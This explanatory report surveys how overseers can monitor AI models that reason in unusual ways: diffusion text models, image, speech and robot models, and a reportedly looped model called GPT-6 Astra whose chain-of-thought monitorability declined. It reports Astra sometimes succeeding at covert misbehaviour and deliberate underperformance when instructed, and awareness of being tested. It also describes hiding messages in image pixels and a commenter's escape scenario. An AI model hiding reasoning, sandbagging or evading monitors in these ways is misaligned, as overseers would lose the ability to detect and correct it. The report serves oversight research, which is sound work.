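*Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measured how closely the order in which DiffusionGemma accepts its tokens follows their order in the text, on a scale where 1 is strictly left to right and 0 is no relation. Scores were between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended answers, and about zero for JSON, a format for structured data. Larger stretches of text followed the left-to-right order more closely than single tokens did.

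The record of when the model accepted each token gives an overseer some idea of how it built an answer, but the record is coarse. In mathematics, code and open-ended answers, the model accepted about 13 to 26 tokens at a time, and nothing shows which of those tokens depended on which others. In 380 of 600 answers, the model also withdrew at least one token it had accepted.

Asaria and colleagues also tested whether the model's confidence when it accepted its tokens predicted correct answers. Confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well on mathematics problems (AUROC 0.75) but no better than guessing on factual questions (0.47). An alarm based on entropy would therefore catch some mathematical errors but few factual ones.

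Tools that depend on a fixed writing order need other changes. An overseer can replay DiffusionGemma from the border between two canvases using only the transcript, but replaying from partway through a canvas also requires the draft, the vectors and the step number, which sets the temperature. A watermark that splits the vocabulary according to the preceding token would fail if that token later changed, but it could use the last finished canvas instead.

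Checking that a provider runs the advertised model would also be harder. A token's probability depends on the draft the model had when it chose that token, and the finished text doesn't contain that draft. DiffusionGemma can still write from left to right with the same weights, so an auditor could get a probability for every token that way, but those probabilities would apply to left-to-right writing rather than diffusion.

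### Following a feature across layers and steps

In an ordinary model, a layer and a position are enough to locate a hidden state, but in a diffusion model the state at the same layer and position changes with every step because the rest of the draft has changed. A model with 30 layers and a canvas of 256 tokens produces 7,680 states in one pass and about 92,000 over 12 steps. Researchers using a sparse autoencoder have to decide which of these states to train it on and how to compare them.

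Wang, Jiang and colleagues trained autoencoders at six layers in each of two diffusion models, Dream and LLaDA. At each layer, they trained one on positions that were still blank and another on positions that already had a token. States at blank positions reflect guesses in progress, while states at filled positions reflect a token already in the model's input. The training texts had different shares of blanks so that the features would cover the whole generation process. A language model then described each feature, and another tried to predict from the description which texts would activate it. Many features had meanings people could understand.

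The researchers tested whether the models used these features by strengthening individual ones at every step and scoring the output for the matching concept and for fluency. In the deepest layers, the diffusion models typically scored 2 to 10 times higher than comparable left-to-right models. This is encouraging for interpretability, but anyone with access to the hidden states would also have an effective way to change what the model writes.

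A label may not stay accurate for long. The researchers had Dream solve 800 mathematics problems, filling in one token per step over 128 steps, and compared the strongest features at each position from one step to the next. When the model filled in its most confident guesses first, features at blank positions changed early and then settled, but in the deep layers they kept changing even after the token was in place. If a model writes "bank" while its features suggest a river, then writes "loan" further along, the features at "bank" may move towards money. An overseer who read them only when the word appeared would then have the wrong meaning.

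Different concepts also form at different times. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) tracked features for topic, sentiment and style in four diffusion models. In MDLM, a small masked model, topic features completed half their growth in the first 2 percent of the steps, while sentiment features took 23 percent. In LLaDA, sentiment formed early, and topic and style formed over a wider range of steps. In Dream, all three formed in the last quarter. A probe that read only the early steps would therefore detect the topic in MDLM but miss it in Dream.

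An overseer could save computation by running a probe only when the concept it detects normally forms, but would have to measure that timing separately for each model. Features don't transfer easily between models either. Zhou and colleagues compared MDLM with SEDD, which has the same architecture and training data but a different training objective. The two models' feature directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.08.

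Existing autoencoders remain more useful when the same model is trained further. Autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream worked about as well on the instruction-tuned version as autoencoders trained on that version, except at the deepest layer tested. This exception matters because features in the deepest layers had the most influence on the text.

Each DLM-Scope autoencoder covers one layer at every step of writing. It can follow a feature from step to step, but nothing connects that feature to one in the next layer. *SharedSAE* (2026) removes this limit for image-generating models by training a single autoencoder on several parts of the network and on every step. A text version would let an overseer see in which layer and at which step a concept first appeared, and how it spread from there.

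Attribution has the same extra dimension. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, developed a method that runs a model with and without its prompt, keeps the draft the same, and divides the difference among the prompt's tokens:

sum of the tokens' scores = score of the answer with the prompt − score without it

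The score of an answer is the logarithm of its probability. If the prompt about the spider raised that score from −3 to −0.5, the calculation would divide the 2.5-point increase among the prompt's words. "Spider" might get 1.8, "legs" 0.9 and "many" −0.2, meaning that "many" counted slightly against the answer. The same calculation works for any layer and step.

Aswal and Hudelot tried the method on DiffuGPT-M, a small model with 24 layers, using ProsQA puzzles like those given to Coconut. When the model answered correctly, most of the support came from facts on the path to the right answer. This pattern was strongest in the later layers and faded over the steps, so a reading from the last step alone would have missed much of it. The method takes little compute, and they recommend it as a first check before experiments that change the hidden states directly.

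All of these tools are new. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes research on the inner workings of masked diffusion models as still emerging. Most results so far concern sentiment, topics and puzzles, which are very different from deception.

### Should the vectors count as readable?

Redwood Research thinks they shouldn't, because the model didn't learn to produce them in pretraining. Redwood considers the transparency study worthwhile but doubts that interpretability can fully replace a readable chain of thought. It predicts that interpretability methods will work less well as models get larger.

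LLaDA and Dream pass Redwood's test, but Redwood is uneasy about that. It expects large amounts of reinforcement learning to make the drafts of such models even harder to follow, and it accepts that a stricter definition could reasonably count these models as deep too.

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. Redwood's rule has to work before training, when there is no model to experiment on. Engels and colleagues examined a finished model, DiffusionGemma, and found good evidence that its vectors contain mostly ordinary guesses. That evidence should count when judging DiffusionGemma, but as they acknowledge, it may not apply to the next model. Much more reinforcement learning on outcomes, for example, could make the vectors far harder to read. They also warn that putting a vector into words can make deceptive reasoning look harmless.

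Repeating the 3 percent test after each stage of training would catch a model that began to store useful information in its unlikely tokens, because cutting them would start to lower its scores. The test wouldn't catch a model that used likely tokens as a code, because those tokens would survive the cut, or one that stored information in the exact weights of the blend.

Google DeepMind used a single stage of reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers and to teach it to reach them in fewer steps. This roughly quadrupled the number of tokens the model finishes per pass. Fewer steps shorten the path through the vectors, but they also give an overseer fewer drafts to inspect, with larger changes between them.

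A larger canvas would have a more serious effect. A 5,000-token chain of thought now takes about 20 canvases, and only finished text passes from one to the next. With a 5,000-token canvas, the model could write the whole chain at once, in any order, and revise its first line after working out its last.

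## What happens to oversight when a model works in images, sound or movement?

DiffusionGemma writes in an unusual order, but its drafts still consist of words. A model that draws, speaks or moves a robot arm produces output that has no entries in a text vocabulary. People can look at a picture or listen to a recording, so this output is easier to inspect than a hidden state. But most automatic tools need text, and converting the output to text can remove information that matters for oversight.

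### Four designs

**Learned codebooks.** A developer can turn images and sound into something like tokens. An encoder converts each patch of an image into a vector, and the system replaces that vector with the closest entry in a fixed list, the codebook. The match is rarely exact, so many systems encode the difference with a second codebook, then a third. Suppose a patch has the vector (3.2, 1.1), and the closest entry in the first codebook is entry 17, which stands for (3, 1). The difference is (0.2, 0.1). If entry 204 in the second codebook stands for (0.2, 0), the patch becomes the pair 17, 204.

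*LongCat-Next* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Meituan that represents images with eight codebooks of 16,384 entries each. Each entry carries up to 14 bits, so the eight entries at one image position can carry 112 bits, compared with about 18 for a Gemma 4 token. An overseer can save the codes exactly, and the model gives each one a probability, so replays and entropy alarms should still work. But an overseer can't look up what a code means, as they could with a word. The codes started with random embeddings, and the model learned how to use them during training. The model in *NextFlow* (2026) instead starts with the image tokenizer's own vectors, so its codes have some connection to how an image patch looks from the start of training.

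An overseer could compile a dictionary by collecting the patches that produce each entry. This might work for a first codebook, where an entry could mean fur or blue sky. Entries in later codebooks are harder to label because they correct the entries from earlier ones. The codebook in *UniWeTok* (2026) has 2¹²⁸ possible entries, or more than 10³⁸, which is too many for anyone to label.

**Continuous patches.** Other models have no codebook. NextStep-1, which the Chinese company StepFun released in 2025, attaches a small "flow head" to a language model. The language model produces a hidden state h, and the head uses it to turn random noise x into an image patch over many small steps:

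new x = x + step size × v(x, h, t)

Here v is the direction in which the head has learned to move x, and t is how far along the process is. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) explains that the robot model π0.5 generates its motor commands in a similar way.

The flow head outputs continuous values instead of logits over tokens, so there is no list of rejected alternatives and the logit lens has no natural target. A model that also writes text still has an unembedding matrix, but training the flow head doesn't require the hidden state for an image patch to correspond to a word. To estimate the model's uncertainty, an overseer would have to run the head many times and measure how much the results vary. To build an attribution graph, a researcher would have to choose a quantity other than a logit to explain, such as how far the gripper moves left.

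**Text as pixels.** PIXEL, a research model from 2022, receives text as a picture and learns by filling in hidden patches of it, so it needs no vocabulary. DeepSeek-OCR, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in October 2025, uses pictures only as input. It compresses a page image into a small number of vectors, and a language model writes out the text in ordinary tokens. DeepSeek reported about 97 percent accuracy when the page contained up to ten times as many text tokens as vectors, and about 60 percent at twenty times.

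An overseer of such a model can read both the page and the output. However, a safety filter could read the page differently from the model and miss faint grey writing that the model picks up. A developer might also store an agent's old notes as pictures to save space. The notes would still have been written in words first, but at high compression the agent could misread them, and overseers could no longer tell from the log exactly what the agent was working from.

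*MOSS-Speech* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of voice system. A cascade transcribes the user's speech, has a language model write a reply, and reads the reply aloud. A text-guided model processes the speech directly but produces text along with its own speech. A direct model goes from sound to sound with no written step.

LongCat-Next, a text-guided model, can write each stretch of text before the matching audio. The model in *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) writes each word just before speaking it. A monitor could read this text before the user hears the reply. MOSS-Speech, a direct model, speaks without writing text first, so the overseer gets only a recording. The last four of its 36 layers exist in two versions, one for text and one for speech codes, and a spoken reply needs only the speech version.

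Robot models of this kind, called vision-language-action models, take in a camera image and a written instruction and output motor commands. An overseer can read the instruction and watch the arm. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that receive only the current image and the same instruction at every step. They can't store hidden information between steps, so a long hidden plan has little chance to develop. That would change if a developer gave them a memory made of vectors.

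### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose a user tells a voice assistant, "I've stopped taking my tablets," and it replies, "Well, I'm sure you know best." The reply approves of the decision if the voice is warm and mocks the user if it is sarcastic. The transcript is the same in both cases, so a text classifier has to give both replies the same score.

Ba, Yi and colleagues collected 32,561 audio clips for *Beyond Content* (2026), of which 6,728 are harmful only because of how the speaker delivers them. They tested whether AI models could identify this kind of harm and measured the results by F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the harmful clips and raises few false alarms. Out of 100, GPT-4o Audio scored 0.3, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.6, and a classifier trained on the collection scored 83.3. GPT-4o Audio still gave the right answer 71.5 percent of the time, because it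 almost never flagged a clip and most clips have a harmless delivery.

The trained classifier had an advantage because it had learned from similar clips. More than a third of the collection is synthetic. GPT-4o wrote harmlessly worded sentences for those clips, and a speech program read them in voices chosen to sound menacing or suggestive. Real speakers may be subtler than these voices. On an older collection, whose labels depend only on the words, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 72.3 percent, only slightly above GPT-4o Audio's 69.2 percent.

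A model may also encode a tone of voice that it cannot describe. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles. Linear probes on the models' audio encoders identified the style 82 to 85 percent of the time, against 14 percent by chance. The researchers then asked three of the models to describe the tone.

| Speaking style | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
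|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 1% | 94% | 15% |
| Laughing | 17% | 85% | 51% |
| Sad | 4% | 30% | 2% |
| All seven styles | 20% | 54% | 23% |

Chroma labeled "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven speaking styles, even when the speaker was laughing. Qwen2-Audio also relied mostly on the words, although a probe on its last layer could still identify the style 79 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni has nearly the same audio encoder but was also trained to speak, which Koduru and colleagues think led it to keep track of tone. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, which, for example, counted Qwen2.5-Omni as wrong when it described a sad recording as "sleepy".

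So asking a model what it heard is a poor substitute for a probe. However, the experiment covers only speech that the models listened to, from four speakers. Koduru and colleagues did not establish whether the models use tone when they generate speech. An overseer could check the reply about the tablets by running the recording through a separate audio encoder and probing the encoder.

Besides tone, a transcript can leave out who is speaking and where they are. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) covers cases where the right response depends on this information, such as a child asking a question that would be harmless from an adult. An AI judge that listens to recordings may still go by the words alone. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tests such judges by changing the delivery and keeping the words fixed, mainly with synthetic speech. An overseer could run the same check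 on a judge before relying on it.

### Do images and speech still point to words inside a model?

Most models that accept images consist of an image encoder, a language model, and a small network that connects them. Each image patch becomes a vector in the language model's input, so researchers can apply the logit lens at its position. For a patch showing a plate, *Encoded but Unused* (2026) found nothing useful in the early layers, then "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found mostly commas and words like "a" and "in", even in late layers. After the researchers removed a direction that text had imposed on all the patches, the lens gave "bench" and "refrigerator" instead. An overseer who saw only the first result would have wrongly concluded that the states were unreadable.

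In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) replaced the vocabulary with example captions. They ran about three million image captions through the language model and saved the hidden states of the words. For each image patch, their method finds the most similar saved states and returns their words and captions. For example, a patch of a tall building matched "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories, which makes clear that the word means floors.

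Across 15 models, an AI judge found an average of 68 percent of patches interpretable with this method, compared with 24 percent with the logit lens and 32 percent when patches were matched to the input embeddings. The reason seems to be that image patches enter the first layer already resembling text states from the middle layers, so looking for matches at the model's input or output works less well. The judge agreed with people fairly well, but it counted a patch as interpretable if any of five words fitted. In nine of the models, the language model was also frozen, so training could change only the connecting network, which encouraged it to produce vectors the language model could already use.

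An overseer can learn from these results what a model sees, which is different from what it intends to do. *Encoded but Unused* puts the image before the question in its tests, so the patch states are the same whatever the user asks.

Speech models provide better evidence, because the same positions can show what a model predicts will come next. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) studied models that read and write speech codes. In a 28-layer model, the logit lens showed mostly speech codes in the first two layers, then text until about layer 25, and speech codes again at the end. When the input was the spoken phrase "The capital of the United Kingdom is", "London" appeared in the middle layers. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, the middle layers of the listening model likewise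 pointed to "cons" once the user had said "pros and".

Sternberg and colleagues counted a spoken word as found if it ranked in the lens's top ten at any layer while the model processed it. They then varied the training of one model, Llama 3.2 3B. "Mixed" data switches between speech and text within a sentence.

| Starting point | Further training data | Spoken words found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained text model | Speech, text, one third mixed | 49% |
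| Trained text model | Speech, text, two thirds mixed | 49% |
| Trained text model | Speech, text, five sixths mixed | 3% |
| Trained text model | Speech and text, never mixed | 4% |
| Trained text model | Speech only | 0.2% |
| Random weights | Speech, text, one third mixed | 2% |

The architecture is the same in every row. A developer could therefore make a speech model almost unreadable to the logit lens by changing only its training data, and a description of the architecture would not show the change. Developers have a reason to avoid this, because models whose states were easier to read as text also tended to do better on factual questions when tested in speech.

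Even a good text reading of a speech model's internal states leaves out how the speech sounds. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) used the logit lens on two speech models and found words from the transcript in both, though far more in Ultravox than in Qwen2-Audio. The vocabulary has no entries for pitch and loudness at each moment, but probes on Qwen2-Audio's last layer could account for 48 percent of the variation in pitch and 86 percent of the variation in loudness. An overseer of a speech model would therefore need probes as well as the logit lens.

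MOSS-Speech has separate final layers for speech and text, which could give overseers another tool. While the model speaks, an overseer could also run the shared layers' output through the text layers to see what the model would have written. This would need testing, because the text layers were trained to continue text, and their output might not match the speech.

### Features in image generators

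Researchers can't use passages of text to name a sparse autoencoder's features in an image generator. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) instead named features in FLUX.1, a generator with 12 billion parameters, by using the images themselves. They painted blue the areas of each image where a feature was active, had Google's Gemini describe what those areas had in common, and then checked whether Gemini could use the description to recognise new examples. The features did better on this test than FLUX.1's individual neurons.

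A few directions accounted for most of the variation in FLUX.1's hidden states, and at first more than 99 percent of the autoencoder's features never activated. Rescaling the states so that every direction varied equally brought the inactive share below 30 percent.

The names were a less reliable guide to what a feature does. Strengthening an "anime style" feature changed the picture when the prompt was "A cartoon" but not when it was "A person". An overseer could use such a feature to detect a style, but couldn't count on it to produce or suppress that style in every image. The researchers also trained most of their autoencoders on small images that the model generated in a single step, and didn't study how features change as a picture takes shape.

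### Features in robot models

Many robot models start as models of images and text, and they keep some of that vocabulary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) studied models that reuse rare text tokens as motor commands. Each neuron in a feedforward block adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, so the researchers multiplied those vectors by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens each one made more likely. Fewer than a quarter of the neurons had switched to predicting motor commands, and many of the others still promoted groups of related words.

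In simulation, activating neurons associated with "fast" made the arm move 28 percent further on average than activating those associated with "slow", even though training on robot data had never taught the model which motor commands were fast. So a vocabulary readout can be useful even for a model that no longer outputs words.

An overseer can't use the language model's unembedding matrix to read every part of every robot model. π0.5, for example, generates its movements in a separate network whose vectors have a different number of dimensions from the language model's, so the matrix doesn't fit them. Reading that network requires probes or autoencoders.

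Autoencoders on robot models have had mixed results. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of them on five models and tested them by replacing the model's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions. In the original OpenVLA, this reduced the success rate to zero at every layer except the last, because small errors were enough to make the model select the wrong motor command. In π0.5, averaging the states of the 50 action positions before reconstructing them cut success from 89.9 to 3.3 percent, even though the reconstruction captured more than 95 percent of the variation. The remaining few percent must have contained what the robot needed to tell one stage of the task from another, and an overseer who judged the autoencoder by its reconstruction score would have missed the loss.

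Grant and colleagues also found a reason to distrust feature names. They recorded π0.5's hidden states during one task and inserted them while the model was doing another task in a different scene. In 99.6 percent of 1,968 attempts, the arm followed the path from the recorded task. On a real robot, they moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or another block. The states had encoded a place on the table rather than an object. A feature an overseer has labelled "black bowl" might likewise represent the spot where the bowl usually is, and the label would look correct until somebody moved the bowl.

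Ahmed and colleagues address part of this problem with stricter naming. They name features from a fixed list, such as "gripper near the bowl" or "gripper closing next", and keep a name only if it also holds in attempts not used to choose it. They then force some of the features on to see whether the robot acts accordingly. In OpenVLA this worked for 12 of 14 kinds of movement. The arm moved in the named direction in at least 92 percent of steps, up from at most 25 percent.

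The monitor uses these features to detect and explain failures. Suppose the gripper closes before it reaches the bowl. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is not, the monitor attributes the failure to a decision to close too early, rather than to an error in locating the bowl. On π0.5, the named features detected failures with an AUROC of 0.991, compared with 0.988 for the full hidden states, and gave half as many false alarms.

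Earlier work by Swann and colleagues found that at most one in ten features in such models was general and the rest responded only to particular scenes. Ahmed and colleagues blame this on averaging all the positions in a camera frame into one vector. The π0.5 result from Grant and colleagues supports this explanation, though another robot model, SmolVLA, tolerated averaging. A dropped bowl is an easy failure to label, and these tests don't show whether the same features would reveal a robot competently doing something harmful.

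### Could a model reason in pictures?

A model could generate pictures as steps in its reasoning, not only as its final product. For instance, it could solve a maze by drawing the maze with a line through it, looking at the drawing, and then answering.

Sheffield and colleagues call such a drawing a tricky case, but would count it as readable if the model learned to make images by imitating real ones, the images keep their ordinary meaning in the reasoning, and nobody trains the model by backpropagating through them. As far as they know, ChatGPT's reasoning with images so far only transforms pictures the user supplied and doesn't generate new ones.

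If a model solved a maze by drawing a line through it, a person could check the line faster than a written list of turns. But the drawing wouldn't show why the model rejected the other routes, and it has far more room for a hidden message than text does. In a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, a model could store 10,000 bits by making each pixel one shade lighter or leaving it alone, and nobody would see the difference.

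Oversight also depends on how the model represents images. A model that draws with a codebook chooses one entry at each position, and this choice blocks backpropagation much as sampling a text token does. Continuous patches don't block it, so a developer could more easily train them into a private code, perhaps without meaning to.

There is also less reason to trust pictures than text. Models learn from vast numbers of written explanations in which each sentence supports the next. Their training data contains far fewer series of drawings that work through a problem, so they learn less from imitation about how to use a picture as a step in an argument.

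Redwood's rule is a reasonable starting point for a model that nobody has trained yet. After training, an overseer could adapt the paraphrase test for written reasoning by redrawing each picture in another style, or adding a little noise, before the model looks at it again. If the maze looks the same to a person but the model now gets lost, it may have been relying on something other than the line. As with text, the overseer would first have to check that the model can handle redrawn pictures in general.

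## Are frontier developers moving away from tokens?

The leading language models still read and write tokens. The clearest sign of change is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly does more of its computation between tokens.

### What is known about Astra's design

On 1 September 2026, The Information cited an anonymous source who said that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth, another name for looping. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, Kahn (2026) writes that only part of the architecture is looped. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that the news, if true, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

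Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4, from 2023, couldn't do much in one step, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down a lot of its reasoning. Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny the looping, and that OpenAI gave no further detail when asked.

The factor of two limits how much a model can loop its layers. A model with as many layers as GPT-4 would reach the limit if it ran all of them twice, or if it ran a quarter of them five times and the rest once.

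A looped transformer can write a chain of thought like any other model, and Astra does. Some of the coverage overstated the change, including Kahn's, which says that the only text a looped transformer produces is its final answer. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all.

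### A less informative chain of thought

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. The company had used three kinds of monitor to run its 2025 evaluation suite.

| What the monitor saw, besides the inputs | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths; the gap narrows for longer chains |
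| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. At the same reasoning setting, its chains of thought were much shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and more were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, most of the difference disappeared.

The weakness remained in two tests. In one, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of that opinion. Duzan and Stickland had found the same weakness in other models when nobody pointed out the influence.

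Astra's better score for actions is only partly good news. In some tests, its final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. In another, Astra scored higher because it was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at hiding what it had done.

Astra also has far more control over its chain of thought. When its chains of thought were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, it followed instructions about how to write them 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. OpenAI compares chains of similar length because longer ones are harder to control.

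In one example, Astra solved a physics problem while alternating capital and lowercase letters throughout its reasoning. In another, OpenAI told it not to think about a trivia question, so it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, though the question may have required only recall. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to misbehave without being noticed, it sometimes succeeded, including at deliberately doing badly in evaluations. In a sabotage test, a sensitive monitor with access to the full record caught almost everything, but the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice didn't always treat the sabotage as urgent. OpenAI decided to release the model because its evaluations showed that Astra was better aligned. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour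 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of alignment.

If Astra can't disguise reasoning it needs, the main risk comes from harmful tasks it can do without written reasoning. The size of that risk depends on how much it can do that way.

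### How much can Astra do without writing?

Researchers express this as a **no-CoT time horizon**. They estimate how long each task in a test suite would take a person, have the model answer immediately, and fit a curve to its success rate:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ˢ)

Here t is the time a person would need, s controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

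*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applies this method to Astra with 37 benchmarks from the Think Fast suite. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes on the suite's short-answer benchmarks. Astra's horizon is hard to estimate because the model scored at least 98 percent on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite has too few long tasks to show where it starts to fail. The estimate for the short-answer benchmarks depends on how the researchers handle this.

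| Treatment of the benchmarks | Astra's 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Use them as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Add ten imaginary ones with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assume Astra fails them all | 18.7 minutes |
| Remove those where its performance hardly varies | 9.2 minutes |

The researchers estimate a horizon of 8 minutes to an hour and think 15 to 40 minutes most likely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone. A horizon of 15 to 40 minutes would be 5 to 13 times GPT-5.5's. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

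The imaginary benchmarks are a weak point. Astra would presumably fail some very long tasks, but the number of such tasks is a guess. With three imaginary benchmarks instead of ten, starting at four hours, the median estimate rises to 43 minutes. The 16 benchmarks that give a usable horizon of their own have a median of only 2 to 3 minutes, but they exclude the benchmarks where Astra does best.

Changes in accuracy are easier to interpret because they don't depend on any assumption about missing tasks.

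| Task, answered immediately | GPT-5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Harder abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Many of the largest gains are on tasks where each step depends on the result of the one before. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. But it improved very little at sudoku, which also involves many dependent steps, so the gains don't extend to all sequential reasoning.

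Memorised answers could inflate these results. The benchmarks are public, and if the questions or close copies were in Astra's training data, the time a person would need is a poor measure of how much reasoning Astra did. None of the corrections for missing long tasks deals with memorisation. Testing on new problems would, and so would changing the names and numbers in old ones, as Kurtulush did with smaller models.

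Astra can also sometimes do better with more text even when the text contains no reasoning. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt, its accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. This doesn't show which architecture Astra uses, because an ordinary transformer can also use extra positions to do more work in parallel.

Commenters on the post disagreed about the danger. One argued that a few minutes of human-equivalent thought is enough for a model to consider escaping and look for harmless-seeming ways to explore the idea, and that it could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another thought that even an hour was too little for long-term planning or for getting past good monitors.

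Astra's limited reliability supports the less worried view, at least for now. On the curve with a horizon of 18.7 minutes, Astra succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about a minute and a half. A plan with five separate steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, would work about 3 percent of the time. However, the benchmarks have known answers and are mostly puzzles and exam questions, so nobody knows how well the curve describes scheming.

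### Did the architecture cause this?

Pachocki said before the release that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". A few days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other models and tool use. Developers have to supervise many of these, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.
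- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write anything down.

In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) also questions whether looping has much to do with hidden reasoning. According to the introduction to a Chinese translation (华尔街见闻, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*), Raschka thinks a stronger model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. Within the GPT-5.6 family, Luna needs 80 percent more tokens than Sol to perform similarly, and nobody concludes that Sol is less interpretable.

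This explains shorter chains of thought well, but it doesn't explain how Astra became able to do so many more steps without writing them out. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is also consistent with the architecture having contributed.

Looping could plausibly matter more than a depth figure suggests. Suppose a model has to name the capital of the country where a certain author was born, and it stores facts like these mainly in its early layers. By the time an ordinary model has worked out the country, the vector has already passed the layers that could supply the capital. A looped model can send the vector through them again. Doubling the depth this way could let the model follow a chain of facts that it couldn't before, even if it had stored every fact in the chain.

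OpenAI's denial in the system card also covers only Astra's control of its chain of thought. The company is "quite confident" that architecture didn't cause the change in that control, but it doesn't say the same about what Astra can do without a chain of thought.

OpenAI's November 2026 study supports this distinction. OpenAI examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-written text affect the same two abilities. Reinforcement learning and model-written text can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. What a model can do without a chain of thought improves with lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any later training) and with some changes to the architecture.

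A model with lower perplexity predicts text better. People often leave out their working when they write, so a web page might contain "43 × 34 = 1462" with no intermediate steps. To predict the 1462, the model has to do the multiplication internally, so pretraining rewards it for reasoning without writing out the steps. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that base models' perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished models can do without a chain of thought, and adds that architecture can increase this ability further.

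The two explanations overlap because developers adopt new architectures partly to predict text better. If looping lowered Astra's perplexity, someone could truthfully credit the improvement to better pretraining even though looping caused it. To separate the two, researchers could train a looped model and an ordinary one to the same perplexity, then have both answer without a chain of thought. If the looped model did better, looping would have an effect beyond better prediction.

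Capability probably accounts for a good part of the change, since OpenAI's results link perplexity to no-CoT reasoning. Monitoring also seems to be getting harder generally. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) tracks the properties that monitoring depends on across AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. It reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers expected. If only looped models were affected, that would suggest the architecture is responsible, but outsiders mostly don't know which models loop.

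### What would developers gain from each design?

**Looping** has the strongest commercial appeal. Kahn refers to studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. That figure needs careful interpretation, because looping doesn't reduce the arithmetic needed to run a layer. A 40-layer model that runs 20 of its layers twice does 60 layers of work but stores the weights of only 40. It therefore needs a third less memory for weights than a 60-layer model, but about the same amount of arithmetic. It saves arithmetic only if it performs as well as an ordinary model that uses more.

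Extra loops take more memory for the cache and can complicate serving. If some tokens need four loops and others 16, a server handling many users at once has to keep some of them waiting or use more complicated scheduling. Looping also adds steps without adding weights, so it gives a model no extra room to store facts.

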